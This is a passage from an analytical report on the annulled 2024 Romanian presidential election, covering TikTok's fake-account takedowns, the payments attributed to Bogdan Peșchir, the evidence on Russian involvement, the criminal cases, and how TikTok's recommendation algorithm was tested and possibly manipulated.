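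| 17 December 2024 | 21 | 123 | Romania | Nicolae Ciucă and the National Liberals |
| 17 December 2024 | 68 | 2 | Moldova | Iurie Ciocan and the Social Democrats |
| 17 December 2024 and 7 January 2025 | 27,217 | about 3 per account | Turkey | AUR and, to a smaller extent, Georgescu |

TikTok found the last network in stages, announcing 4,453 accounts on 17 December and banning another 22,764 by 7 January. Their operators used invented identities and mostly posted comments about the election. TikTok concluded that somebody had paid a seller of fake engagement to run the accounts, but it did not know who had given the orders.

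Follower counts are a fair guide to the reach of accounts that post videos, but not to that of accounts that comment. A comment under a popular video can reach that video's audience even if the commenter has no followers. The low follower counts therefore don't show that these networks were harmless. Measuring the reach of their comments would require knowing how many they posted and how many people saw them, and TikTok has published neither figure.

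TikTok also removed ordinary fake engagement in Romania, deleting more than 115,000 fake accounts, 7 million fake likes and 11 million fake followers between September and 6 December. Companies sell fake engagement to shops and musicians as well as politicians, and TikTok did not break down the totals by candidate, so it is unclear from them how much went to Georgescu. Analysts at InfoRadar (2025), a Romanian defence ministry site, observed that most of the removals came only after the first round.

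### TikTok's denial

TikTok's strongest statement against the SRI became public more than a year later, in the US House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026). Staff of the Republican-led committee had obtained TikTok's letters to the European Commission under subpoena and used them to argue that the EU censors political speech. According to the report, TikTok wrote on 7 December 2024 that it had neither found nor received any evidence that 25,000 accounts were working together for Georgescu. On 13 December it told the Commission that it had detected three covert operations during the election period. None came from Russia, and only the small one run from Romania promoted Georgescu.

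The committee's staff concluded that the documents undermine the case for interference. President Dan replied that the references to Romania only partially reflected the answer of a single private company (Năstase (2026), in *Nicusor Dan*). TikTok also had an interest in the answer, because the Commission was asking whether the company had failed to control risks to the election, and overlooking a network of 25,000 accounts would have been an obvious failure.

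In late November TikTok said it had found no covert influence operation linked to the presidential election, according to Romania Insider's *TikTok rejects Romania's allegation of preferential treatment given to far-right presidential candidate*. About a week later it announced that it had removed two. Ten days after the letter of 7 December it reported the network run from Turkey, and by January that network was larger than the alleged network it had found no evidence of. The House staff's account of the Romanian election leaves out the network run from Turkey. Veridica's *FAKE NEWS*, a Romanian fact-checking article about the reaction to the House report, also objects that TikTok had publicly admitted to several covert networks.

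The network TikTok reported was close in size to the SRI's 25,000 accounts, but the descriptions differ. The SRI described accounts directly associated with Georgescu's campaign that published election material and gained followers. TikTok described commenters with hardly any followers who mainly promoted AUR, whose own candidate was Simion. The prosecutors' 20,000 commenting accounts resemble TikTok's network more than the SRI's. Nobody has published a comparison of the three sets.

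TikTok also wrote in the letter that nobody had presented it with evidence. If that is true, the Romanian authorities had not given the company a list of the accounts by the day after the annulment. TikTok had publicly encouraged them on 6 December to share their intelligence.

Different definitions may explain some of the disagreement. TikTok (2024) defines a covert influence operation as a network of accounts that work together to mislead people or TikTok's systems. A thousand real supporters who follow instructions from Telegram may not fit that definition, while the SRI would count them as part of a coordinated campaign. Both could then be right about the volunteers, but this would not explain where the other 24,000 accounts came from.

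### How researchers detect coordination on a video platform

Outside researchers usually cannot see who owns an account, so they look for accounts that behave more alike than chance would explain. This is fairly simple on X, because coordinated accounts often share the same link or repost the same message within seconds. It is harder on TikTok, where reposts are rarer and users constantly copy and rework one another's videos.

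*Detecting Coordination on Short-Video Platforms* (Wohlert, Vega and colleagues, 2025) describes which features of a TikTok video stay the same when it is copied in different ways. If someone downloads a clip and uploads it again, the pictures and speech stay the same, but TikTok gives the sound a new identifier, and the description may change too. A *duet* places the old video beside a new one. A *stitch* plays part of the old video before the new one, so only some of the speech matches. Because no single feature catches every case, the researchers compared music, speech, images, descriptions and hashtags separately, and linked two accounts on each feature that matched closely enough. They studied 24,463 videos from the two weeks before the 2024 European election in Germany. Different features picked out different groups of accounts, including some with similar usernames that were active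 only around the election.

*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (Luceri, Salkar and colleagues, 2025) examines about 793,000 videos by 238,000 users from the 2024 American presidential campaign. The researchers record traces of each user's behaviour, such as posting in the same five-minute interval as others or using the same hashtags in the same order. They link users who share these traces and give more weight to rare ones, because thousands of people use the same popular hashtag by coincidence. Then they discard links below a set threshold and examine the dense groups that remain.

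Some of those groups looked like campaigns. Their accounts had near-identical usernames, posted videos in the same format with AI-generated voices, and used split screens that helped them avoid moderation. TikTok had suspended or removed only a small fraction of the suspicious accounts. Similar speech, duets and stitches did not help identify suspicious groups, probably because ordinary users copy each other in the same ways.

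Software that detects coordination by matching posts can mistake strangers for a network. Suppose 600 fans who have never met each post a copy of the same clip of Georgescu on a horse, with the same song and hashtags, between six and eleven one evening. If they post at random times, about ten posts will fall into each of the sixty five-minute intervals. A program that links accounts with matching posts in the same interval would connect about 3,000 pairs of strangers and display them as sixty close-knit groups.

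A stricter rule, flagging only accounts that match on several evenings, would avoid flagging almost all the fans. If the fans copy a new clip on each of three evenings, the chance that any given pair falls into the same interval all three times is one in 216,000 (60 × 60 × 60). There are 179,700 possible pairs, so on average fewer than one would match every time. The rule would still flag thirty accounts that one person runs with a script, because they would match every evening.

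But this works only if the fans choose their times independently. If a Telegram channel sends them a clip at eight o'clock each evening and urges them to post it at once, the same real people will match night after night and look just like the scripted accounts on these measures. This closely resembles the Romanian case, where Propagator supplied real supporters with clips, hashtags and emoji. Wohlert and colleagues warn of a similar problem with popular songs, which can link videos about different subjects.

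A lower threshold for coordination would catch more hidden networks but also flag more innocent fans, while a higher one would miss operators who vary their posts. Any published count of coordinated accounts therefore needs to include the rule used to identify them, which the SRI left out.

### What data would settle the scale

The most useful step would be to compare the SRI's 25,000 accounts with the 27,217 that TikTok banned and the roughly 20,000 in the prosecutors' case. If the lists largely overlap, most of the alleged network consisted of paid commenters, and much of their work was for AUR. If they do not, either there were several large networks or the SRI mistakenly counted many genuine supporters.

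TikTok's records could separate fake users from real ones. Sign-up dates, contact details and device information would show whether a few people controlled many accounts, and daily activity would show whether the old accounts became active together on 11 November. Investigators would also need to separate activity before 24 November from activity after it. The same measurements for Lasconi's, Ciolacu's and Simion's supporters would show how much copying and synchronised posting was normal in a Romanian campaign. Propagator's timestamped messages could show how many posts followed its instructions.

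Outsiders cannot rebuild this from public pages, because TikTok deletes an account's posts when it bans the account. The SRI complained in its first note that TikTok's research tool provides less data than researchers can collect from public pages themselves. The DSA gives researchers a right to ask platforms for data, and *The Great Data Standoff* (2025), a study of that right, uses the Romanian election as a test case. In December 2024 the Commission ordered TikTok to preserve its files on the vote, so much of the evidence should still exist. An independent examiner could compare the lists of accounts in confidence and publish only the number of accounts that appear on more than one.

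## Who organised and paid for the campaign

Comparing the lists of accounts could show which of them worked together, but not for whom. Arguments about Georgescu's campaign often confuse three questions: who promoted him, who paid the promoters, and whether a foreign state directed them. Volunteers can promote a candidate without pay, a rich admirer can pay promoters without taking orders from anyone, and a government can help a candidate who has never spoken to its officials.

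*Attribution* means establishing who organised, paid for or directed an operation. The Romanian evidence varies in strength. Some of it shows *direction*, meaning that a particular person gave the money or the instructions. Some shows only *similarity* to an operation that another government ran elsewhere. Some shows only *benefit*, meaning that Georgescu gained from something but there is no sign that the people responsible were working for him.

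### Bogdan Peșchir's payments

Georgescu told the electoral authority that his campaign had cost nothing. Meanwhile, a TikTok user called "bogpr" was paying people who praised Georgescu. According to *How TikTok Almost Won the Presidency for Romania's Far-Right Candidate* (Šlerka and Stănoiu, 2024), the intelligence services traced the account to Bogdan Peșchir, then a 36-year-old programmer who dealt in cryptocurrency, and found that he had paid TikTok users $381,000. The authorities searched his home in Brașov, in central Romania, and seized $7 million from him.

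The official total has changed several times since.

| Date | Source of the figure | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Intelligence services | $381,000 | Payments to TikTok users |
| December 2024 | Prosecutors, at the time of the searches | over €1 million | Donations from the "bogpr" account |
| March 2025 | Prosecutors' first accusation | $879,000 | 265 counts of voter bribery |
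| October 2026 | Indictment | $290,225 | 874 gifts and transfers |

The last sum is about a third of the one before it, although the number of separate acts more than tripled. Prosecutors may have split the same payments into smaller units and dropped those they could not tie to the vote. The indictment contains only one charge, corrupting voters, but the earlier investigation was broader. Radio Moldova's *Romanian politician accused of illicit TikTok campaign* lists money laundering and computer fraud among the offences under investigation at the time of the searches, when prosecutors suspected that the money came from crime.

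Prosecutors announced that indictment on 9 October 2026. *Bogdan Peschir, financier of Calin Georgescu's TikTok campaign, indicted for bribing voters* (Pușcaș, 2026) reports that they accuse Peșchir of paying people to persuade voters to choose Georgescu, from the evening of 13 October 2024 to 27 November, three days after the first round. Most of the money, $251,065, went to 105 users as 868 gifts on TikTok, an average of about $290 a gift. He sent another $39,160 to two people in six cryptocurrency transfers, the last of them on the day after the vote.

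The total covers only these 874 payments, so it includes nothing for the roughly 20,000 commenting accounts that prosecutors had earlier connected with Peșchir's money. The indictment will not settle who paid for those comments.

When prosecutors questioned Peșchir in March 2025, his lawyer said Peșchir felt "discriminated against for his political opinions" and had worked in the cryptocurrency market for about seven years (Romania Insider's *Romanian court keeps under preventive arrest financier of pro-Russian politician Georgescu* (2025)).

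### How a livestream gift works as a payment

During a TikTok livestream, viewers can buy virtual coins and spend them on gifts, which appear on screen as small animations. TikTok credits the streamer, who can turn the credit into cash after the company takes its share. Most gifts are tips worth a few cents or a few dollars.

A large gift can encourage a streamer to promote a candidate without a contract or written instructions. If a streamer praises Georgescu and a viewer immediately sends her $300, she has a reason to praise him again, and other streamers who are watching have a reason to do the same. TikTok's ban on political advertising does not obviously apply because nobody has bought an advertisement, and no campaign code appears on the screen because the payment looks like an ordinary gift from a viewer.

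According to the prosecutors' account in Dediu (2026), *Bogdan Peșchir a fost trimis în judecată pentru coruperea alegătorilor*, Peșchir systematically paid influential streamers, who disguised the work as creative activity in long live sessions. Prosecutors say he joined the sessions and steered the topics so that support for Georgescu seemed to follow naturally from values the participants shared. He also gave gifts directly to viewers who said they would vote for Georgescu, and users came to believe that such a vote would earn them a gift.

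Large gifts can also buy attention. Mediafax's *„Le-am dat șah-mat la TikTok. Punem președinte nou”* (2026), citing the case file, reports that Peșchir told people around the campaign he had the money and the methods to bring streams promoting Georgescu to the top of TikTok's rankings.

Livestream gifts are hard for an electoral authority to see because they never pass through a campaign's accounts, but they are much easier than cash to trace afterwards. Prosecutors could date Peșchir's payments to the minute and add them up to the cent. They still have to convince a court that a gift to a streamer amounts to bribing a voter. If the judges regard the gifts as payment for publicity, the case would look more like undeclared campaign spending, which is a different offence.

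### What Georgescu's team knew

The messages in the case file suggest that Peșchir approached the campaign first. Eleven days before the first round, he wrote to someone involved in it, offering "a few ideas and a lot of money". *Stenograme din dosarul finanțatorului campaniei pe TikTok a lui Călin Georgescu* (Pricop, 2026) identifies Peșchir's contact as a volunteer who had helped collect the signatures Georgescu needed to stand. Over the following days, Peșchir wrote about influencers, tests on several accounts and ways of making the candidate more visible.

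If the prosecutors have dated the payments correctly, Peșchir had already been sending gifts for a month by then. That makes it less likely that the campaign recruited him, but it does not rule out that they worked together afterwards. Mediafax reports that Georgescu and his campaign coordinator heard about what Peșchir was doing. Someone using Georgescu's account also wrote to him: "I'm deleting the conversation. I advise you to do the same."

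That message is the evidence most awkward for Georgescu. It shows that someone who controlled his account was in touch with the donor and did not want a record of it. But it does not prove that Georgescu wrote it, because candidates often let their staff run their accounts. A wish to delete messages also does not show that the campaign was telling Peșchir whom to pay.

There is stronger evidence that Peșchir directed other people. In Mediafax's *„L-ai plătit pe Makaveli?”* (2026), prosecutors say he used donations to draw five named influencers, including one known as Makaveli, into promoting Georgescu. They began promoting Georgescu intensively about two weeks before the vote. When someone asked Peșchir privately whether he had paid Makaveli, he replied, "I've checkmated them on TikTok." Police also searched addresses in Bucharest and nine counties in 2025 as part of a voter-bribery investigation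 into pro-Georgescu influencers, according to Romania Insider's *Romanian prosecutors investigating two pro-Georgescu influencers for voter bribery*.

This part of the promotion has a named payer, a list of recipients and a stated purpose. The evidence shows that Peșchir directed it and that Georgescu's team knew about him, but not that anyone was backing Peșchir.

### The campaign meant for another candidate

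Some of the money that helped Georgescu seems to have come from the National Liberals, then in government, whose own candidate was Nicolae Ciucă. In December 2024 the Romanian investigative site Snoop.ro reported that the party had paid for influencers' videos about an unnamed ideal president, under which commenters supplied Georgescu's name. *Stenograme* (Buciu, 2026) describes the prosecutors' arrest request for Peșchir, which also concerns a campaign for Ciucă that was diverted and adapted to support Georgescu.

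This could have happened in two ways. Commenters may have hijacked the videos after the influencers posted them, which would have been easy because the videos described no one in particular. A viewer who hears that a president should be upright and balanced, then sees Georgescu's name repeatedly in the comments, will probably conclude that the video is about him. Alternatively, someone between the party and the influencers may have changed the instructions. Parties usually hire agencies to deal with small influencers, and the agencies use services such as FameUp, an app that connects influencers with brands. The message can change at any of these steps.

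Neither version implies that the National Liberals meant to support Georgescu, and the party had no evident reason to pay for a rival's victory. Its money benefited him, but investigators would need to find out who redirected the campaign.

After the first round, a different party, AUR, helped Georgescu more deliberately. Journalists from the Romanian site Context.ro found 18 websites linked to AUR that presented themselves as news portals and promoted him through Facebook advertising. Šlerka and Stănoiu report that sites linked to the party spent €46,000 on promoting him between 26 November and 2 December, about €6,600 a day. Peșchir's payments in the indictment come to about $6,300 a day. By then AUR's own candidate had lost and the party was supporting Georgescu. The spending cannot explain the result of 24 November because it came later, but it shows that undeclared promotion continued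 after the authorities had begun looking for it.

### The evidence on Russia

In the files, the intelligence services pointed to Russia mainly by noting that the influencer campaign resembled "Brother by Brother", a Russian operation in Ukraine that had also worked through people with small followings. The resemblance is fairly weak evidence of Russian involvement, because paying many small influencers is an ordinary commercial technique. If Snoop.ro is right that a Romanian party paid for the original videos, the resemblance is even weaker evidence of who was behind them.

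The cyber-attacks on the election computer systems are a separate matter from the promotion of Georgescu. The SRI could not identify the attacker. Proof that Russia was responsible would show serious interference in the election, but not that Moscow had paid for or directed anything on TikTok. The attacks may also have been unrelated to any one candidate.

The most substantial evidence came in September 2025, when the Prosecutor General's office published a report on the campaign. Dan presented it to European leaders the following month. According to the Green European Journal, prosecutors described a Russian-linked operation involving four advertising companies, AdNow, MGID, Geozo and AdsKeeper. The companies built a network of fake social media pages, AI-generated material and cloned websites that imitated trusted news outlets and public institutions. They also used native advertising,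 paid items designed to look like the ordinary articles around them.

The network allegedly worked in two stages. First, more than 2,000 Facebook pages, channels on Telegram, TikTok and YouTube, and a collection of clickbait sites attracted people who responded to anti-government stories. Then, as the vote approached, the operators used the same outlets to support Georgescu. Building an audience in advance would be valuable to anyone planning an influence operation, because finding receptive people is the hard part. It would also help to explain how an outsider found supporters so quickly.

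If the prosecutors are right about the two stages, the network is stronger evidence than similarity alone, because somebody decided to turn it towards one candidate. The published account does not identify the client. Advertising companies place material for whoever pays them, so a company's links to Russia do not establish that a Russian official gave the order. The client might have been a Russian agency, a businessman hoping to please the Kremlin or a Romanian buyer who wanted a ready-made audience.

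The four companies' network also differs from the one that made the case famous. Prosecutors have published a count only of Facebook pages, whereas the Court and the SRI concentrated on TikTok. TikTok said that none of the covert networks it had found came from Russia. This is only weak evidence that Russia did not direct the activity on TikTok, because a Russian client could have hired the operators in Turkey.

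When prosecutors indicted Georgescu in September 2025, Prosecutor General Alex Florența called him "the beneficiary of Russia's hybrid war actions", according to Romania Insider's *Former presidential candidate Călin Georgescu sent to trial*. Florența said those actions included cyber-attacks on key institutions, disinformation and aggressive promotion on social media. In that phrase, he accused Russia of directing the operation but did not accuse Georgescu of working with it, since a beneficiary may not have asked for the help or known where it came from.

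### The criminal cases

The courts are dealing with several cases that people often discuss as one. Only Peșchir's is directly about paying for the campaign.

| Person | Accusation | Latest reported stage | Connection with the 2024 campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peșchir | Corrupting voters | Indicted in October 2026; at liberty; file sent to a court in Brașov | Gifts and transfers to people on TikTok |
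| Georgescu, with Horațiu Potra's group | Attempted coup, with Georgescu as an accomplice; he also faces a charge of spreading false information | Indicted in September 2025 | Mainly events after the annulment |
| Georgescu | Promoting fascist ideas and the cult of war criminals | Past the preliminary stage, so the trial can proceed | Five alleged acts between 2020 and 2025 |
| Nobody named | Complaints about the annulment itself | Criminal file opened in July 2026 | The authorities' conduct, not Georgescu's |

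In the coup case, prosecutors say that Potra, who led a group of mercenaries, planned to stir up unrest after the Court cancelled the election and then overthrow the government. Police stopped members of the group before they reached Bucharest and later found $3.3 million in cash. Potra fled the country. Florența said in September 2025 that he was seeking asylum in Russia, according to Newswav's *Romania charges ex-presidential candidate Călin Georgescu over coup attempt*. If so, that suggests he considered Russia friendly, but it doesn't show that Russia sponsored him. The alleged plot also came after the first round, so even a conviction would do little to establish who had promoted Georgescu in November.

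Georgescu rejects the charges and has compared the indictment with the prosecution of Donald Trump, according to Marica (2025), *Romania’s former presidential candidate Călin Georgescu rejects coup attempt charges*. According to bne IntelliNews' *Former Romanian presidential candidate on trial for far-right propaganda*, the separate propaganda case concerns his public promotion of fascist and legionary ideas, the latter from Romania's own fascist movement. He left custody for house arrest in November 2026.

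Prosecutors began investigating Georgescu in February 2025 partly on suspicion of illegal campaign financing, but neither the coup case nor the propaganda case includes that charge. A judge could therefore convict him in both without deciding whether he knew who was paying for his promotion.

The last case in the table concerns the annulment itself. Prosecutors confirmed in October 2026 that they had opened a file after receiving 600 complaints about it (Marin (2026), in *Parchetul General confirmă că a deschis un dosar penal*). They opened the file *in rem*, which means that they are investigating an alleged act and have not identified a suspect. Opening it is not a finding that anyone acted illegally.

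### Dan's statements and the missing report

On 27 November 2026 President Dan told journalists in Brussels that Romania had annulled the election over undeclared campaign spending, not Russian influence, Popescu reported. AUR had spent that week arguing that the claim of Russian influence was a pretext, so his remark sounded like a concession.

Dan posted a clarification on Facebook the same afternoon, and Agerpres carried it. He wrote that he had been speaking only in the strict legal sense. The Court's reasoning does not refer to Russian influence. One of its grounds concerns the non-transparent use of digital technologies, which applies whether the operator was a state or someone else. He added that this did not rule out a Russian attempt to manipulate the vote. He called the 2024 election one episode in a long hybrid war against European democracies and said that the Prosecutor General's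 report had already proved Russian influence.

The two statements are consistent, because a court can cancel an election over hidden campaign funding without finding out where the money came from. But Romanians had good reason to be surprised. On the day of the annulment, Iohannis had blamed a foreign state, and many later accounts, including the Green European Journal's, say the ruling was based on foreign interference. The former judge Cristi Danileț accused Dan of deepening the confusion around the annulment (Tescan, 2026, *Cristi Danileț îl critică pe Nicușor Dan după declarațiile despre alegerile prezidențiale*).

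Dan has spoken more definitely about Russia on other occasions. He has said that Georgescu benefited "without a doubt" from infrastructure that Russia had created. On 3 December he went further and said that Georgescu had had connections with the Russian Federation. "Connections" could mean payments or instructions, but it could also mean meetings or shared acquaintances. His report is supposed to include the evidence.

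President Nicușor Dan's report on the annulment has missed two target dates. He first suggested he would probably release it by the end of January 2026, and his officials later moved the date to the end of April. On 6 June he promised it "within a reasonable time" and declined to set a deadline (Ilie, 2026, *Raportul privind anularea alegerilor, „într-un termen rezonabil”, anunță Nicușor Dan*). In August the presidency widened its subject to two decades of Russian hybrid action. By mid-September he was again explaining why he had not published it (Ionescu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan spune de ce nu a publicat încă raportul*), and on 27 November it was still unfinished. He has suggested that the state could eventually disclose about 90% of what it has gathered.

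The wider scope may not help settle who was behind the campaign. Showing that Russia has tried to influence Romania for twenty years should be fairly easy, and few people outside AUR's camp would be surprised. That history makes Russian involvement in 2024 more plausible, but it cannot show who hired the commenters or who redirected the videos meant for Ciucă. A long report with little about the few weeks of the campaign would leave the dispute largely unresolved.

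### What strong attribution would need

A convincing attribution traces a post that voters saw back to the person who wanted it there. TikTok traced fake commenting accounts to a seller in Turkey but did not get as far as the buyer. Device and login records can show that one company ran the accounts, and the company's order and bank records can then show who bought the comments. If the buyer was an intermediary, investigators have to trace the intermediary's money in turn, until they reach someone who was spending their own funds or acting on an official's instructions.

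For Peșchir, prosecutors have an account, the recipients, the sums and messages about the purpose of the payments, but they have not traced where his money came from. His lawyer says he earned it from cryptocurrency. Investigators can check this in part, because many cryptocurrencies keep a public record of every transfer. The record shows transfers between digital wallets but not who owns them, so investigators would also need customer data from the exchanges where he traded. If the money was his own, he looks like a wealthy supporter. If it arrived shortly before he spent it, from a source he cannot explain, the suspicion that he was a front for someone else becomes much stronger.

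To show that the Russian state directed the campaign, investigators would need evidence tying an official, or a company acting for one, to the promotion of Georgescu in particular. The best evidence would be a contract, payment or instruction dated before the promotion began. An intercepted conversation could also serve if a second source confirmed it. Shared techniques, pro-Russian views and Moscow's satisfaction with the result would not be enough.

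Investigators should also test the rival explanations. The services compared the campaign behind the videos meant for Ciucă with a Russian operation, but it seems to have had a Romanian customer. For each part of the promotion, investigators should work out what evidence they would expect if a domestic party, an admirer or a commercial agency had been responsible, and then look for it.

Intelligence services sometimes have good reason to withhold sources and intercepts. They can still state how confident they are in each link, separate what they observed from what they inferred, and let a judge or a parliamentary committee with security clearance examine the withheld material. The SRI did little of this in December 2024.

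## What TikTok's recommendation algorithm did

The videos and comments promoting Georgescu could reach most Romanians only if TikTok's recommendation algorithm passed them on. Nobody outside the company can yet say what the algorithm did in November 2024. TikTok has published a general description of how it works. Researchers have tested the algorithm with new accounts, but only after the first round or in other countries. The European Commission has been investigating TikTok since December 2024 and has announced no finding about the election.

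### How the For You feed chooses a video

TikTok's *Introduction to the TikTok recommendation system* describes how the platform chooses videos for each user. The software gathers many videos that have passed moderation. For each one, it estimates how likely the user is to like, share, comment on, finish or skip it, and combines these estimates into a single score. It sorts the videos by score and replaces some that are too alike, such as several with the same sound. It also applies fixed rules, such as including creators from the user's own region and excluding videos by users under 16.

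The estimates depend on what the user has watched, finished, liked and skipped, on details of the video such as its hashtags, sound and length, and on other people's behaviour. If you and a stranger both engaged with the same two videos, and the stranger engaged with a third, the system may predict that you will like the third.

In an explanation for users, TikTok describes finishing a longer video as a strong sign of interest and being in the same country as its creator as a weak one. The explanation doesn't give the numerical weights. Accounts with many followers usually get more views, but neither follower numbers nor earlier hits are direct factors in the ranking, so a nearly unknown person can reach millions. According to Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026), the feed relies heavily on signals users give unintentionally, such as how long they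 watch.

A new video has no record of viewer reactions, so the system has to show it to some users first. TikTok says it sometimes shows people videos outside their usual interests, partly to learn what is popular with a wider range of audiences. If early viewers watch to the end, comment and share, the system raises its estimates for similar users and shows the video to more of them. Their reactions then affect the next estimates. If early viewers swipe away, the estimates fall and the video stops spreading. In its explanations, TikTok mentions no fixed stages and does not say how many users see a new video first, although people often describe the process as a series of ever larger test audiences.

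### Why a small push can matter a lot or very little

Organisers can manipulate this loop through any reaction the software measures, most easily through likes. VSquare reports that journalists at the Czech site Investigace bought a thousand likes for a cat video for less than three euros, and the likes arrived within ten minutes. Romanian prosecutors say the seller, Social Freak, played a role in the campaign Peșchir paid for.

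Fake accounts can also influence recommendations through comments and hashtags, as in the mass commenting that VIGINUM described. They could also exploit TikTok's practice of recommending videos liked by people with similar tastes. If thousands of fake accounts finish popular riding videos and then like a clip of Georgescu on a horse, the system could recommend that clip to real people who watch riding videos. This follows from TikTok's description of its system, but nobody has published evidence that the Romanian networks worked this way.

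TikTok has a rule against copied clips, but the organisers on Telegram taught volunteers to get around it. TikTok also says that spam, including videos that try to increase traffic artificially, may be ineligible for the feed.

How much a push achieves depends mainly on how real viewers react afterwards. In a simple model with invented numbers, the system shows a video in rounds, and each showing leads, on average, to a fixed number of new showings in the next round. Organisers add 1,000 showings at the start. If the video bores people and each showing leads to only 0.5 new ones, the push produces about 2,000 showings in total and dies out. If each showing leads to 0.9 new ones, the push produces about 8,800 showings after twenty rounds. At 1.1, it produces about 57,000, and the total is still growing.

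A video that real viewers like enough for its audience to grow by a tenth each round would have spread without the organisers' push. If it normally started with 300 showings, it would need a little over fifteen rounds to reach 1,300, where the push lets it start. The push therefore mostly saves time, which hardly matters for a song but could matter a great deal for a candidate, because voters need to know his name by a fixed date.

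Fake reactions can also distort the algorithm's estimates, making a dull video look like a good one. This works only temporarily, because real viewers who swipe away pull the estimates down again. Organisers therefore have to keep supplying fake reactions for an unpopular candidate, but may need only a few at the right moment for one with real appeal. The 2.1 million comments in the prosecutors' case suggest a sustained supply, but nobody can tell which situation applied to Georgescu without knowing how real viewers responded.

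### Manipulation, popularity and special treatment

People who say that TikTok's algorithm promoted Georgescu may mean that outsiders manipulated it, that it responded normally to real enthusiasm, or that TikTok treated him differently from other candidates. The hashtag #calingeorgescu received more than 73.2 million views in seven days, according to figures cited by VIGINUM, but a high view count is consistent with all three explanations.

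The evidence that outsiders tried to manipulate the algorithm is strong. Volunteers followed instructions written for that purpose, and somebody paid for thousands of fake accounts. It is less certain that they succeeded. According to the BBC's *The TikTokers accused of triggering an election scandal*, TikTok said that the three covert networks it had disrupted during the campaign had "limited reach". InfoRadar objects that TikTok's report does not explain how its algorithms could have amplified interactions with one candidate in the days before the first round, despite the accounts and posts it deleted. TikTok could support its claim by publishing how often it recommended Georgescu's videos because of reactions from accounts it later banned.

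The algorithm can also turn an obscure video into a hit without any manipulation. *#TulsaFlop* (Bandy and Diakopoulos, 2020) compared videos in which more than 600 TikTok users called for collective action against a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa, Oklahoma, with other videos by the same users. One user with fewer than 20,000 followers got over two million plays for a video about the rally, although none of that user's other videos had passed 100,000. Using a statistical model, the researchers attributed the extra plays to higher engagement, not to any systematic boost for this kind of video.

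Engagement could also explain Georgescu's rise. But that would rule out algorithmic bias only if the engagement was genuine. If someone bought likes and comments, manipulation could have produced the engagement that drove the views.

The claim that TikTok favoured Georgescu originated in the defence council's complaint about the missing candidate label. VSquare reports that, according to the declassified files, TikTok's algorithm also classed openly political posts from accounts linked to Georgescu as entertainment, which allowed them to circulate even on election day. TikTok denies favouring him, and told the Romanian site Context.ro that reports about the election were misleading and that most candidates were present on the platform.

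If the files are right, Georgescu escaped restrictions meant for political content, but TikTok may not have intended this. Software could easily mistake a clip of Georgescu doing judo for entertainment if someone else posted it. To show that he got special treatment, investigators would have to compare how TikTok classified similar videos of Lasconi, Simion and Ciolacu, and nobody has published such a comparison. It is also unclear whether a label would have reduced his reach, since TikTok's public list of ranking signals does not include labels but TikTok describes the list as incomplete.

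These explanations can be true together. Paid commenters may have brought Georgescu his first viewers, some of whom liked him and shared his videos, while the missing label left many of them unaware that they were watching a candidate's campaign.

### What test accounts have shown

A *test-account audit* uses new accounts with controlled behaviour to see what a platform recommends. Global Witness, a campaigning organisation, ran such tests on TikTok around both Romanian votes. Nieman Lab explains that for a similar test in Germany, Global Witness created new accounts on factory-reset devices so that the platforms had no past behaviour to draw on.

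In May 2025, days before the Romanian run-off, Global Witness reported that TikTok was recommending up to three times more far-right content than other political material to accounts that behaved neutrally. Renew Europe (2025), the liberal group in the European Parliament, called for an urgent investigation. Two of its Romanian members asked the European Commission what it was doing about the problem (Barna and Vasile-Voiculescu, 2025, *Inquiry on DSA enforcement*).

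TikTok rejected the results. It told Brussels Signal (2025) that each Global Witness study had used only three to nine accounts, in sessions of 10 to 20 minutes, and that nobody had repeated the tests. Global Witness replied that TikTok had repeatedly failed to explain how it ranks election content, and that this method was the best available until it did.

The small number of accounts is a serious weakness, because the videos in a feed depend on one another. If an account lingers on a nationalist clip early in the session, that may shape the next twenty videos. Sixty videos shown to three accounts are therefore closer to three observations than to sixty. Still, Global Witness got similar results in Romania, Germany and Poland, which makes chance a less likely explanation. A flaw in the shared design could also have produced all of these results.

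It is also hard to say what a balanced feed would look like. In Poland, TikTok showed the test accounts five times more content supporting the nationalist Karol Nawrocki than the centrist Rafał Trzaskowski. Global Witness considered this suspicious because Trzaskowski's official account had 12,000 more followers and nearly a million more likes. But other people post many of the videos about a candidate, so a neutral algorithm could produce a similar feed if Nawrocki's supporters posted far more than Trzaskowski's. Global Witness also argues that right-wing posts tend to attract more likes, shares and comments because they are often provocative. If so, an algorithm that promotes posts with more engagement would favour them even if it applied the same rule to everyone.

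The digital-rights group ApTI ran a longer audit of the Romanian re-run, described in Ștefănescu's *Cine, ce vede* ("Who sees what"). Four volunteers each took a factory-reset phone with a new SIM card and opened new accounts on TikTok, Facebook and Instagram. Three posed as adults aged 21, 37 and 44 and followed only the official accounts of the eleven candidates. The fourth posed as a 16-year-old boy and followed only educational and gaming accounts. From 28 April to 18 May 2025, each volunteer spent half an hour a day on each platform, watching videos for 5 to 30 seconds each and never liking, sharing or commenting.

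On TikTok, the adults saw more political posts from ordinary people's accounts than from the candidates they had chosen to follow. Posts from Dan's and Simion's official accounts appeared about equally often (124 and 112 times). This does not contradict Global Witness's findings, which covered all far-right content, not just the candidates' own posts. Political content did not decline on the days before and during each vote, when Romanian law forbids campaigning. On 17 May, the day before the run-off, more than 80% of the posts in the 16-year-old's TikTok feed were political.

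Ștefănescu cannot explain why TikTok would show more and more political videos to a user who could not vote and had expressed no interest in politics. The test's design may be one reason, because the volunteers watched political videos for about as long as others, and a system that relies heavily on watch time could treat that as interest. Many Romanians may also have been watching political videos that day. Neither possibility justifies showing posts marked as campaign advertising to a declared minor, which the audit also recorded. The volunteers did not give each post an identifier, so they may have counted the same video several times.

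*TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) is the best model for how to audit the algorithm. The researchers opened 21 new accounts every week for 27 weeks and made them appear to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. On the first day, software watched up to 400 Democratic or 400 Republican videos on each partisan account to signal the account's political leaning. For the next six days, it watched whatever the For You feed recommended, ten videos at a time, with an hour's pause between batches. Three accounts a week skipped the first stage and served as a neutral comparison.

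Only 323 of the 567 runs met the researchers' criteria, because TikTok's bot detection shut down some accounts and internet failures stopped others. The researchers paired Democratic and Republican accounts from the same state and week, and compared the same number of recommendations for each. Three language models classified the videos by majority vote.

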